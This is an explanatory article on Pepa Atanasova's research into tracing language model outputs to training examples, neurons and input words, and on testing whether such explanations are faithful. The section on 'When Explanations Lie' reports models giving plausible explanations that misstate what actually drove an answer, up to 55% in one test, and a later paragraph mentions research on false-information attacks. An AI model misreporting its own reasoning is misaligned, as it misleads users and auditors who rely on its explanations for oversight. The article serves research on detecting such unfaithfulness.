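# Pepa Atanasova's work on attributing language model outputs to parametric knowledge and inputs

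## What an output can be traced to, and how an explanation is checked

In language model research, attribution means working out what an output came from. An attribution method scores every candidate cause of a single model answer, which may be a training example, a part of the network or a word in the prompt. Pepa Atanasova, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, builds these methods and tests them, because scores can look sensible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

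The university's computer science department (DIKU, 2024) announced her promotion to tenure-track assistant professor in September 2024. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she has supervised the doctoral students Haeun Yu and Jingyi Sun with Isabelle Augenstein, who heads the department's language processing section. Each student is first author on one of the two main papers on attribution. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares attribution to training examples with attribution to neurons. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares ways of marking the important words in an input.

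### One answer, three questions

Suppose someone asks a model whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and includes a passage that places the riots in Los Angeles County, California, but doesn't give the county's population. The model answers yes. This example is adapted from a fact-checking example in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). There are at least three ways to ask why the model gave that answer.

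Instance attribution means tracing an output to the training examples that shaped it. It is useful for cleaning training data, because a wrong answer may lead back to a mislabelled example. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes. That requires a full training run per example, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would change another.

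An output can also be traced to particular neurons. Someone who wants to correct a single fact without retraining needs to know where in the network to make the change. Neuron attribution offers a location, but researchers dispute whether it is the right one. Yu and colleagues recount that Dai and others changed a model's factual knowledge in 2022 by manipulating particular neurons, while Hase and others found in 2023 that the locations identified by such searches often don't match the weights that can change the fact.

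A reader who only wants to check the answer will care more about which input words the model used. A highlight explanation marks them. In the riots example, Sun suggests the marked words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that separate research communities have answered these questions with much the same tools. They remove something and observe how the output changes, use gradients, or approximate the complicated model with a simple linear one. In this view, the methods differ mainly in what they score. This makes a common set of tests plausible, but it doesn't show whether the scores are right.

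### Memory and context

The riots example needs two kinds of knowledge. The passage gives the place, so the place is context knowledge, which is information in the input. The fact that Los Angeles County has more people than any other county must come from parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and holds in its weights. No highlight can point to the population fact, because it isn't in the passage.

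A model's parametric knowledge can also contradict the text it is given. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an intra-memory conflict, where the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. Studies show that models often ignore a passage that contradicts their memory, but it is hard to predict when they will. Using a set of questions called DynamicQA, Augenstein, Atanasova and others found that altered passages swayed models more on facts that never change than on facts that change often, the reverse of what one would expect. An observer therefore cannot safely infer from the type of question whether an answer came from memory or from the passage. Sun's 2026 tests of context use address this problem.

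### How a neuron gets its score

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). In the riots example, they can connect the name in the question with the same name in the passage. The MLP, or feed-forward, part then processes each token's representation separately. Each neuron in the MLP has one number for each token, called its activation. Earlier work had suggested that the MLP layers are an important store of facts, and Yu and colleagues looked for important neurons there.

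To score a neuron they used integrated gradients, which goes as follows:

1. Set the neuron's activation to zero.
2. Raise it to its actual value in equal steps.
3. At each step, measure the gradient: how fast the probability of the model's answer rises as the activation rises.
4. Average these gradients and multiply by the actual activation.

With *a* for the actual activation, *m* for the number of steps and *P* for the probability of the answer, the score is

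$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}a\right)}{\partial a}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 and the gradients at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Their average is 0.125, which multiplied by 4 gives a score of 0.5, so the neuron gets credit for roughly 50 percentage points of the answer's probability. Using only the gradient at the actual activation, which is zero, would have made the neuron look irrelevant, even though increases at lower activations had raised the probability. The same procedure scores input words by moving in steps from a neutral baseline input towards the numbers that represent the real words.

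### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can mislead even if it is a score from a sound formula or a well-written sentence. In *When Explanations Lie*, a slide deck for a talk she gave in December 2025 and March 2026, Atanasova imagines a model that rates a loan application as high risk. The explanation cites a low credit score and a high debt ratio, but the model had used the applicant's ZIP code.

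That explanation is plausible because it would convince most people, but it is not faithful because it misreports what the model used. Asking people to rate explanations will not expose the difference. Sun and colleagues argue that humans cannot assess faithfulness at all because they cannot see the model's internal reasoning. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators marked, and a high score on that measure does not show whether the model used the ZIP code.

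Atanasova says users need honest explanations to decide how far to trust a system, and auditors need them for oversight. She also notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency for high-risk applications. Developers need honest explanations too: "Finding bugs is hard when the system lies about what it's doing." Deceptive explanations, she adds, also make it difficult to check whether a model is aligned with what people want.

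Atanasova bases her worry on tests of explanations that models write in free text. She reports that one test found up to 55% of them unfaithful and another up to 40%, with large differences between datasets and models. Letting models criticise and revise their own explanations lowered the figure from 55% to 36%, but she notes that this still leaves more than one in three misleading. She would keep using explanations, but wants standard faithfulness benchmarks and more openness about limitations. She favours highlights as a starting point because anyone can remove the marked words and check whether the output changes. On her website, she describes the broader aim as "precise inspection and alignment with end-user needs".

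### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the random baseline

Removal tests come in two forms. A sufficiency test keeps only the parts in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those parts and checks whether the prediction changes. Removing a word means deleting or masking it, and removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero.

A toy classifier labels film reviews by adding up points. Every review starts with 0.5, each "superb" adds 3, each "dull" subtracts 1, and other words add nothing. A total above zero means "positive". The review "superb acting, dull ending" scores 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.5, so its label is positive.

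| Word in the explanation | Keep only this word (sufficiency) | Remove this word (comprehensiveness) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 3.5, positive: passes | −0.5, negative: passes |
| acting | 0.5, positive: passes | 2.5, positive: fails |
| dull | −0.5, negative: fails | 3.5, positive: fails |
| ending | 0.5, positive: passes | 2.5, positive: fails |

"Superb" passes both tests, as it should. But "acting" also passes the sufficiency test, even though it contributes nothing. The extra half point makes "positive" the default, so three of the four words pass. In this example, a method that scored 75% on sufficiency would do no better than picking words at random.

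Both tests therefore need a random baseline, which is the same test run on randomly chosen parts. In the toy example, the baseline for comprehensiveness is 25% with one word removed and a third with two removed, because two of the six possible pairs flip the label. So the random selection has to match the explanation in size. Yu and colleagues draw as many random neurons as the method selects, and Sun and colleagues match the average number of words.

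Even with a baseline, the tests can go wrong. If the review were "superb acting, brilliant ending", with 3 points for "brilliant" too, removing either adjective alone would leave the label positive. Each would fail the comprehensiveness test, although both pushed the label towards positive. Sun raises a different problem: removal can produce inputs unlike anything the model normally sees, so a changed prediction may partly reflect how strange the input is.

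Papers differ in whether a higher or lower comprehensiveness score is better. Sun and colleagues count the predictions that change after removal, so higher is better. Yu and colleagues also define comprehensiveness in terms of changed predictions, but their results table gives the percentage of predictions preserved, so lower is better. A score of 95% would be excellent in the first paper and poor in the second. Other researchers measure the fall in the model's confidence, which can show an effect even when the predicted label stays the same. For sufficiency, both papers count preserved predictions, so higher is better.

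### The 2020 diagnostic study and the work since

Atanasova settled on much of this approach during her doctorate. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested six techniques for scoring input words. Three used gradients, two removed words and measured the effect, and one, LIME, fitted a simple linear model around each input. The gradient techniques produce many numbers per word, which the researchers combined in two ways, making nine variants. They tested these on three types of neural network and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets.

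Each variant received a score on five properties:

- Agreement with human annotations: how far the high-scoring words overlap with those that people marked as important.
- Faithfulness: how much performance the model loses as the researchers mask words in order of importance, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.
- Confidence indication: how accurately the word scores predict the model's confidence.
- Rationale consistency: whether models with similar internal activations on the same input also get similar explanations.
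- Dataset consistency: whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

Masking words in steps avoids an arbitrary choice of how many to remove. The two consistency properties take into account what happens inside the network, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

Gradient techniques did best overall. In each of the nine combinations of task and network, one of them ranked first or second on the average of the five properties, though LIME ranked first in two. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined each word's numbers. On the sentence task with a transformer, one gradient technique averaged 0.796 out of 1 when they used the numbers' overall magnitude (the L2 norm), but 0.364 when they used the mean, probably because averaging smooths out the differences. Random scores averaged 0.201 on the same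 task.

On the film reviews, random word scores averaged 0.517 with the transformer, higher than four of the nine variants. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the length of the texts is the reason, since the reviews averaged 835 tokens and the sentence pairs 27. Without the random scores for comparison, a score of 0.48 for one of the removal techniques might have seemed reasonable.

They also found that high faithfulness did not reliably go with high human agreement, or the reverse, and concluded that the two are separate properties. A single average can hide such differences. For instance, the two removal techniques and LIME were the best at indicating confidence, as expected, since they track changes in the model's output. The later comparison of highlights by Sun and colleagues also measures several properties and includes a random baseline, but some of the properties are different.

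In 2026 the Independent Research Fund Denmark funded a project led by Augenstein and Atanasova on how susceptible language models are to learning false information. The project has a budget of 6,335,736 Danish kroner, and Augenstein's *CV Isabelle* gives its dates as September 2026 to March 2030. Their research group, CopeNLU (2026), advertised for a doctoral student to develop methods that use a model's internal workings to curb false-information attacks, and a postdoctoral researcher to map the kinds of false information that models use at different stages of their life cycle.

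## Tracing a prediction to training examples and neurons

Instance attribution returns a list of training examples, while neuron attribution returns a list of neurons. Checking whether the two agree requires translating one list into the terms of the other, and this translation is the main new idea in the 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues.

They used three small language models, OPT-125m, Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m, whose names give their sizes in millions of parameters. They fine-tuned each one, meaning they trained it further, on three tasks:

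- AVeriTeC: checking real-world claims against evidence, with 2,768 training examples.
- MNLI: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They sampled 10,000 of its 393,000 training examples.
- CommonsenseQA: picking one of five answers to a common-sense question, with 8,767 training examples.

The models got 70–72% of the test examples right on AVeriTeC, 63–72% on MNLI and 44–53% on CommonsenseQA.

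The search for influential examples covered only this fine-tuning data. In the riots example, the model probably learned the population of Los Angeles County in pretraining, so the search could not trace that fact to a source.

### Scoring the training examples

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test example would change if one training example had been left out. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Its gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each weight in the model increases. If a training example and a test example have similar gradients, training on the first also lowers the loss on the second.

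Gradient similarity uses only this idea. It multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{GS} = \nabla L(\text{test}) \cdot \nabla L(\text{train})$$

An influence function also corrects for the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian matrix *H* describes:

$$\text{IF} = \nabla L(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(\text{train})$$

Papers differ in the sign. Here a positive score means that the training example helped.

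The correction can reverse the ranking of training examples. For example, a model with two weights might have a test gradient of (2, 1). If training example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1), gradient similarity gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The influence function also divides by the curvature for each weight. If that is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, A scores 0.5 and B scores 2. The rest of the training data constrains the first weight much more than the second, so A can move its weight much less than B can.

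To save computing time, Yu and colleagues computed gradients only for the classification layer they had added on top of each model. They cite earlier work in which this shortcut gave similar results to using all the weights. The neuron scores came from the MLP layers, so the two kinds of attribution used different parts of the network. This could partly explain why their results differed.

### Translating between examples and neurons

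The first translation, IA-Neurons, turns influential examples into neurons. It takes the most influential training examples for a prediction, runs neuron attribution on each, and keeps the top neuron from each. 100 examples therefore give 100 neurons, possibly with repeats.

NA-Instances goes the other way and ranks training examples by the important neurons they share with the test example. It adapts a formula that search-engine researchers use to grade ranked results:

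$$g = \sum_{\text{shared neurons}} \frac{2^{s_m}-1}{\log_2(m+1)}$$

Here *m* is the neuron's rank in the training example's own list, and *s* is its attribution score there. Suppose a training example shares two neurons with the test example, one at rank 1 with a score of 0.8 and one at rank 3 with a score of 0.3:

- The neuron at rank 1 adds (2^0.8 − 1) / log₂ 2 = 0.741 / 1 = 0.741.
- The neuron at rank 3 adds (2^0.3 − 1) / log₂ 4 = 0.231 / 2 = 0.116.

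The total is about 0.86. A training example that shares only one neuron, at rank 3 with a score of 0.8, gets 0.741 / 2, or about 0.37. The neuron must be on the test example's list, but its rank there does not affect the result.

Both translations rely on neuron attribution. Yu and colleagues found that direct neuron attribution for the test example identified most of the neurons from IA-Neurons, along with many others. The same scoring method produced both lists, which weakens this overlap as evidence of agreement. Neurons that are important for almost every input would appear in both lists even if the influential examples were poorly chosen.

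### Silencing the chosen neurons

Yu and colleagues then ran the comprehensiveness test by setting the top 100 neurons to zero. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Random neurons | Neuron attribution | IA-Neurons, influence functions | IA-Neurons, gradient similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, AVeriTeC | 99.93 | 67.80 | 98.60 | 96.20 |
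| OPT, MNLI | 99.77 | 94.99 | 99.76 | 99.67 |
| OPT, CommonsenseQA | 99.34 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Pythia, AVeriTeC | 99.93 | 99.84 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Pythia, MNLI | 99.90 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| Pythia, CommonsenseQA | 99.65 | 99.84 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| BLOOM, AVeriTeC | 99.80 | 68.80 | 95.20 | 88.80 |
| BLOOM, MNLI | 99.89 | 94.69 | 99.95 | 98.85 |
| BLOOM, CommonsenseQA | 99.48 | 99.67 | 99.75 | 99.92 |

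Silencing the neurons selected by neuron attribution changed almost a third of OPT's and BLOOM's predictions on AVeriTeC. The effect was smaller on MNLI. In Pythia, silencing them had practically no effect, and on CommonsenseQA every method did slightly worse than random. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because Pythia is the middle-sized model of the three.

Yu and colleagues write that IA-Neurons differed from the random baseline by less than one point. Their table has larger gaps on AVeriTeC, up to 11 points for gradient similarity with BLOOM. IA-Neurons may also have been at a disadvantage, because its list contains fewer than 100 different neurons to silence if several influential examples share a top neuron.

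The sufficiency test was more extreme, keeping only the highest-scoring neuron and setting the other MLP neurons to zero. OPT still made the same prediction for 88% of the AVeriTeC examples, but keeping a random neuron instead preserved 87%. Across all models and datasets, no method beat random selection by more than about 1.5 percentage points. The chosen neuron therefore contributed almost nothing to preserving the predictions.

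Even with nearly all its MLP neurons silenced, OPT must still have been using the input on MNLI, where it preserved 88.8% of its predictions. If the silenced model had fallen back on a default label, like the toy review classifier, the full model would have to have given that label 88.8% of the time. The three MNLI labels are about equally common, so the full model could then have been right in at most about 45% of cases, but it was right in 70%.

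### Attention and the dispute over knowledge neurons

Yu and colleagues suggest that the attention layers hold the missing knowledge. This is a hypothesis, because they did not test it by switching off attention heads. Augenstein still described it as a hypothesis in her 2025 keynote.

A simpler reason to expect attention to matter is that the added classifier reads only the last token's representation, so any information it receives about the earlier words must have come through attention. Predictions would depend on attention even if it stored no knowledge and only moved information. Switching off attention heads would therefore not settle the question either, because it would also cut the classifier off from most of the input. Other neurons may carry the same information as the 100 that the researchers silenced, which could explain part of the comprehensiveness result.

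The results also bear on the dispute over whether such searches find the right place to edit a fact. In 2022, Dai and others called the neurons they manipulated "knowledge neurons". Meng and others argued the same year that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts, and that attention later copies them to the output. Hase and others criticised Meng's search method in 2023.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge neurons affect an answer without fully containing a fact. The search that finds them also finds neurons for grammar, such as one for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". Silencing the grammar neurons shifts the probabilities considerably but changes at most about 5% of the model's choices. Similarly, after Meng's method edits a fact about a capital city, GPT-2 XL gives the new answer to nearly all direct prompts but to only about a quarter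 of prompts that reverse the relation.

The silencing results fit this more modest view, at least for classification. They don't refute the claim that MLP layers store facts, because a model may store many facts there that it doesn't need to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Yu and colleagues recommend extending neuron attribution to attention and testing much larger models, which they lacked the computing power to do.

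### Training on the influential examples

To test each method's ranking of training examples, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only the top few percent and compared the accuracy with that from an equal number of random examples. They did the same with the bottom of each ranking.

Random examples gave the best results on AVeriTeC. On MNLI, the examples that NA-Instances ranked *least* influential generally did best. With OPT, the least influential and random examples reached about 55% accuracy, while all the other groups stayed below 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The most influential examples generally did better than the least influential ones only on CommonsenseQA.

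This suggests that the scores are a poor way to pick a small training set, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example from the full training set, not how well a model learns from the top-scoring examples alone. Ten near-copies of a useful example could all correctly receive high scores and still make a poor training set.

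Yu and colleagues blame a lack of diversity among the selected examples. For each MNLI test example, they collected the ten training examples most influential on BLOOM's prediction. Across the whole test set, influence functions selected only 30 distinct training examples, compared with 1,776 for NA-Instances. When the same few examples are given for nearly every prediction, they do little to explain any particular one. The pattern reversed with OPT on CommonsenseQA, where NA-Instances selected 325 distinct examples and influence functions selected 2,017.

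They also compared the groups on vocabulary, length, loss and how similar the model's internal representations of the examples were. A regression linked higher similarity and higher loss to lower accuracy. The MNLI results fit this pattern, with an average similarity of 0.49 for random examples and 0.64 for the top examples from influence functions. The AVeriTeC results don't fit well. The top examples from influence functions were less similar to each other than random ones (0.27 against 0.30) and had a larger vocabulary, but random examples still gave better results. Diversity is probably part of the explanation on MNLI, but another factor must be involved on AVeriTeC.

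The methods also disagreed about which examples mattered. In the top tenth of the rankings, NA-Instances shared fewer than 20% of its selections with either influence functions or gradient similarity. Those two shared more than 80% of their selections with each other, so the curvature correction made little difference here. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found a similar split in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, which compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task, but it was consistent across model families and sizes. The low overlap in the 2024 paper is therefore unlikely to be specific to its three models.

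### Finding dataset artefacts

Influential examples may still help people find artefacts, accidental patterns in the data that a model learns as shortcuts, even if they don't make good training sets. A common shortcut in MNLI-style tasks is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. The HANS dataset tests for this shortcut with pairs such as "The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor". The three models got only 50–51% of HANS right, about the same as guessing.

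Yu and colleagues took HANS examples where a model wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and identified the MNLI training examples that most influenced those predictions. If the word-overlap shortcut caused the errors, the two sentences in these training examples should share many words.

| Model | Top example: NA-Instances | Top example: random | Top ten: NA-Instances | Top ten: random |
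| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | 0.167 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Pythia | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.231 | 0.161 |
| BLOOM | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.162 |

NA-Instances worked well in Pythia. In OPT and BLOOM it was within 0.005 of random, and slightly below random for the top ten. Results from one model, Pythia, are therefore the main support for the paper's conclusion that NA-Instances "generally" finds more overlap, and for Augenstein's later description of artefact detection as a potential application. Pythia is also the model in which silencing the important neurons had almost no effect.

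Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) point out in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* that finding an artefact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. A researcher would also have to change the artefact and see whether the prediction changes.

### Training-data attribution in larger models

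Agreement between methods can't show which is right. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to evaluate them: retraining models on random subsets of the data to check whether a method's scores predict the resulting outputs, and checking whether a method ranks known supporting examples first.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined elements of both. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained again. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained that construction or fact.

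The share of the top ten training examples that had the relevant property varied widely by property. It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which BM25, a simple keyword search, found perfectly. For facts, the best figure was 35% with a general text collection and 26% with Wikipedia. Gradient similarity, one of the two methods Yu and colleagues used, was consistently the weakest of the three that Sindlinger and colleagues tested.

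Many of the apparent misses were relevant in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. It is hard to say how many of these are errors. Removing the sentences about the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on them by only 3.2 percentage points. Models may therefore piece together some facts from indirect evidence or guess them from common answers, in which case there may be no single example to find.

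These models are about as small as those in the 2024 paper. For larger models, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and others, also in 2025, found that BM25 retrieved texts that state a fact better than their influence method did. That comparison is somewhat unfair to influence methods, because the text that states a fact most clearly may not be the one the model learned it from.

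Retraining is a more direct check, but it takes a lot of compute even for modest experiments. The validation in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because the effect of leaving out one example can vary with the randomness of training. The theory behind influence functions assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do.

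Influence scores are therefore useful for shortlisting training examples for a person to inspect, but they are too unreliable to determine who should be paid for their data or which document caused a false answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes in these two uses could do harm. Augenstein adds that attribution takes a lot of computation and requires full access to a model's parameters, and that applying it to only some of the parameters can give contradictory results. As an alternative, she presents tests that vary the question or the supplied text.

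## Tracing a prediction to words in the input

Highlights take less computation to check than influence scores because testing them requires no retraining. But they come in several forms, and researchers had mostly tested each form on its own. Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on three forms in a paper first posted in 2024 as *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* and published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

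### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

The forms differ in the unit that gets a score. For the riots example, Sun suggests these as possible top-scoring parts:

| Unit | Possible explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Single tokens | "Rodney", "California", "USA" |
| Token pairs | "Rodney" with "Rodney"; "USA" with "California" |
| Span pairs | "Rodney King riots" with "Rodney King riots"; "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County" |

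Each pair connects part of the question to part of the passage. Single tokens can't show these connections, which matter in tasks like fact-checking, where the answer depends on how two texts relate. A token pair like "USA" and "California" shows a connection but means little on its own. Spans are runs of neighbouring tokens, so they read more like phrases.

### Scoring tokens and pairs

Sun and colleagues used three scoring techniques, each with one version for tokens and another for pairs.

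The first is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average change in the model's output when a token joins a set of other visible tokens:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all tokens, *S* is a subset of *F* without token *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the tokens in *S* are visible. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the tokens could become visible.

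Suppose only two tokens matter, "USA" and "California". The model's confidence in its answer is 50% with neither visible, 50% with only "USA", 60% with only "California" and 90% with both. "California" adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 40 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. "USA" adds 0 or 30, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full rise of 40 points.

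The version for pairs keeps only the terms in which the other token is already visible. "California" then gets half of 40, or 20 points, and "USA" gets half of 30, or 15. The pair's score is the average of the two, 17.5.

An input of 30 tokens has more than a billion possible subsets, so the researchers estimated the Shapley values with a standard approximation. Even so, these values were the main reason the study needed so much computation.

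The attention method scores a token by the attention weight between it and the first token of the input, and a pair by the average attention weight between its two tokens. Both scores use the last-layer attention head that matters most for the classification. Integrated gradients score tokens as described earlier, and a related method scores pairs by applying a similar procedure to the attention links between tokens.

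### Grouping pairs into spans

The method for finding spans comes from Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. In the version that Sun and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Link every token in one text to every token in the other, with the pair's score as the strength of the link.
2. Find groups of strongly linked tokens with the Louvain algorithm, a method for finding communities in large networks. It starts with each token in its own group and moves tokens between groups as long as this makes the links within groups stronger than chance would predict. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process.
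3. Within each group, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans.
4. Pair the spans across the two texts and average the scores of the token pairs inside each span pair.

This avoids testing every combination of spans, of which there are far too many. But the algorithm doesn't use grammar, so it could return "populous county in" and leave out "most". Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their spans don't always match phrase boundaries.

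### Giving every method the same number of tokens

The top explanation might be one token, a pair of tokens or a pair of spans with six tokens in total. As with the random baseline, explanations must be the same size to be compared fairly. Ray Choudhury and colleagues had earlier adjusted for size by dividing scores by the number of tokens changed. Sun and colleagues instead gave every method the same number of tokens as the span explanation.

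If the top span pair is "most populous county" with "Los Angeles County", it contains six tokens, so the token method gets its six highest-scoring tokens. The pair method gets enough pairs to reach six distinct tokens. Three pairs are enough if they don't overlap, but "Rodney" with "Rodney", "USA" with "California" and "USA" with "Angeles" contain only five distinct tokens, so another pair is needed.

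Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a sufficiency test in which a word's score sets the probability of keeping it. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20 or fewer, and random scores did better than all but one of the real methods. But when Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of words, random scores had the worst average sufficiency score for both models tested.

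### The four tests

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and BART-base on two datasets, SNLI and FEVER. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, and the task in FEVER is to judge whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. They sampled 4,000 examples from each dataset's training, development and test sets.

The first test is faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The researchers hid words by replacing them with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. They masked pieces of the explanation to measure comprehensiveness, and kept those pieces while masking the rest to measure sufficiency. They added one piece at a time, up to the number of tokens in the top three span pairs, and averaged the results. The paper's formula for sufficiency counts preserved predictions, but its plots are labelled "the lower the better", so they seem to show changed predictions instead.

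The second test compares the explanation with the tokens that human annotators marked. It uses average precision, which is higher when the method ranks the marked tokens nearer the top. If annotators marked two tokens and the method ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, which gives an average of 0.83. Much of the human data came from the 2023 project, in which three annotators marked related spans in each of 7,071 examples.

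The third measure is simulatability. The researchers trained a second model with the same architecture to predict the first model's answers. One version received the plain input, and another received the input with symbols around the highlighted parts and numbers for their rank. The score is the difference between the two versions' F1, which combines precision and recall.

The last test, complexity, measures how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. The researchers divide each score by the total, to get shares *p*, and calculate the entropy:

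$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, while three equal scores have an entropy of 1.10. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation, because one part stands out. Entropy doesn't measure how short an explanation is or whether it is right, so a method that gave all the credit to one irrelevant word would get a perfect score of zero.

### Results

Two models, two datasets and three scoring techniques make twelve cases. The table gives the number of cases in which each unit did best.

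| Test | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human-marked tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulatability | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Complexity (one tie) | 4 | 1 | 6 |

For simulatability, the paper's text gives 9 of 12 for spans, but its detailed tables show 10. Spans improved the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points, from 79.9 to 87.8, for BART on SNLI with Shapley values. Tokens improved it by 8.3 points in the same setting.

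Spans win most of the rows, but the random baseline makes their lead less impressive:

- On comprehensiveness, tokens and spans always beat random selection. Token pairs mostly did worse than random when the scores came from integrated gradients.
- On sufficiency, tokens always beat random selection, but spans and token pairs had trouble doing so on FEVER, where the texts are longer.
- On agreement with human-marked tokens, tokens fell below random in 10 of 12 cases, spans in 5 and token pairs in 4.
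- On complexity, token pairs were worse than random scores in 8 of 12 cases.

The random baseline for human agreement was high, at 70–77% on SNLI, probably because the sentences are short and annotators marked much of them. Agreement was much lower when the test also required the right tokens or spans to be paired. The best span method for BERT on SNLI reached 57%, compared with 78% for the tokens alone. Spans did better than token pairs in all twelve cases on this stricter test.

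The simulatability result is limited because the researchers compared explanations with no explanation, not with random highlights. The result also depends on the explanation's format. When they listed the explanation after the input instead of marking it with symbols, spans did best in 8 of 12 cases overall but in only 2 of 6 for BERT.

### Comprehensiveness and human agreement

Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Single tokens were the most comprehensive unit but agreed least with people. Spans agreed more but never ranked first on comprehensiveness.

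A likely reason is that people mark phrases, which contain words the model doesn't need. With a fixed number of tokens, a span method uses some of them on words like "in" and "the". The 2023 study by Ray Choudhury and colleagues supports this explanation. They masked the spans that annotators had marked and measured how much the model's confidence fell per token. Short relevant spans always had a larger effect than random phrases, but on FEVER, random selections mostly had a larger effect than long relevant spans. The long spans that contradicted each other in FEVER averaged about 6.5 tokens, compared with 1.4 for the short ones.

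The trade-off may not apply in general. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found practically no correlation between faithfulness and overlap with human highlights in three larger models. This fits the 2020 diagnostic study's conclusion that the two are separate properties. *ICE* used about 400 examples per model, so it could have missed a weak correlation but would probably have detected a strong trade-off.

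The choice of unit should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a model connected a claim to its evidence will probably find spans more useful. An auditor needs comprehensiveness. In the loan example, the credit score and debt ratio might be sufficient to preserve the "high risk" label, but an explanation that listed only those two would omit the ZIP code. Sun and colleagues note that comprehensiveness isn't always necessary because people prefer explanations with few causes. Such explanations are reasonable for a casual reader, but they may leave out the causes an auditor is looking for.

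The results also depend on the scoring technique. For tokens, attention was the most comprehensive technique with BERT, and Shapley values were the most comprehensive with BART. No technique was best on every test, so a developer would have to run the tests on their own model and data.

### Small models and no human readers

BERT and BART were already old and small when the paper came out, and both tasks use short texts with a fixed set of labels. The researchers chose them because Shapley values take a lot of computation and because attention and gradient scores require access to the model's internals. They say the framework would work with other models, given enough computing power, but they did not show that the results would be the same.

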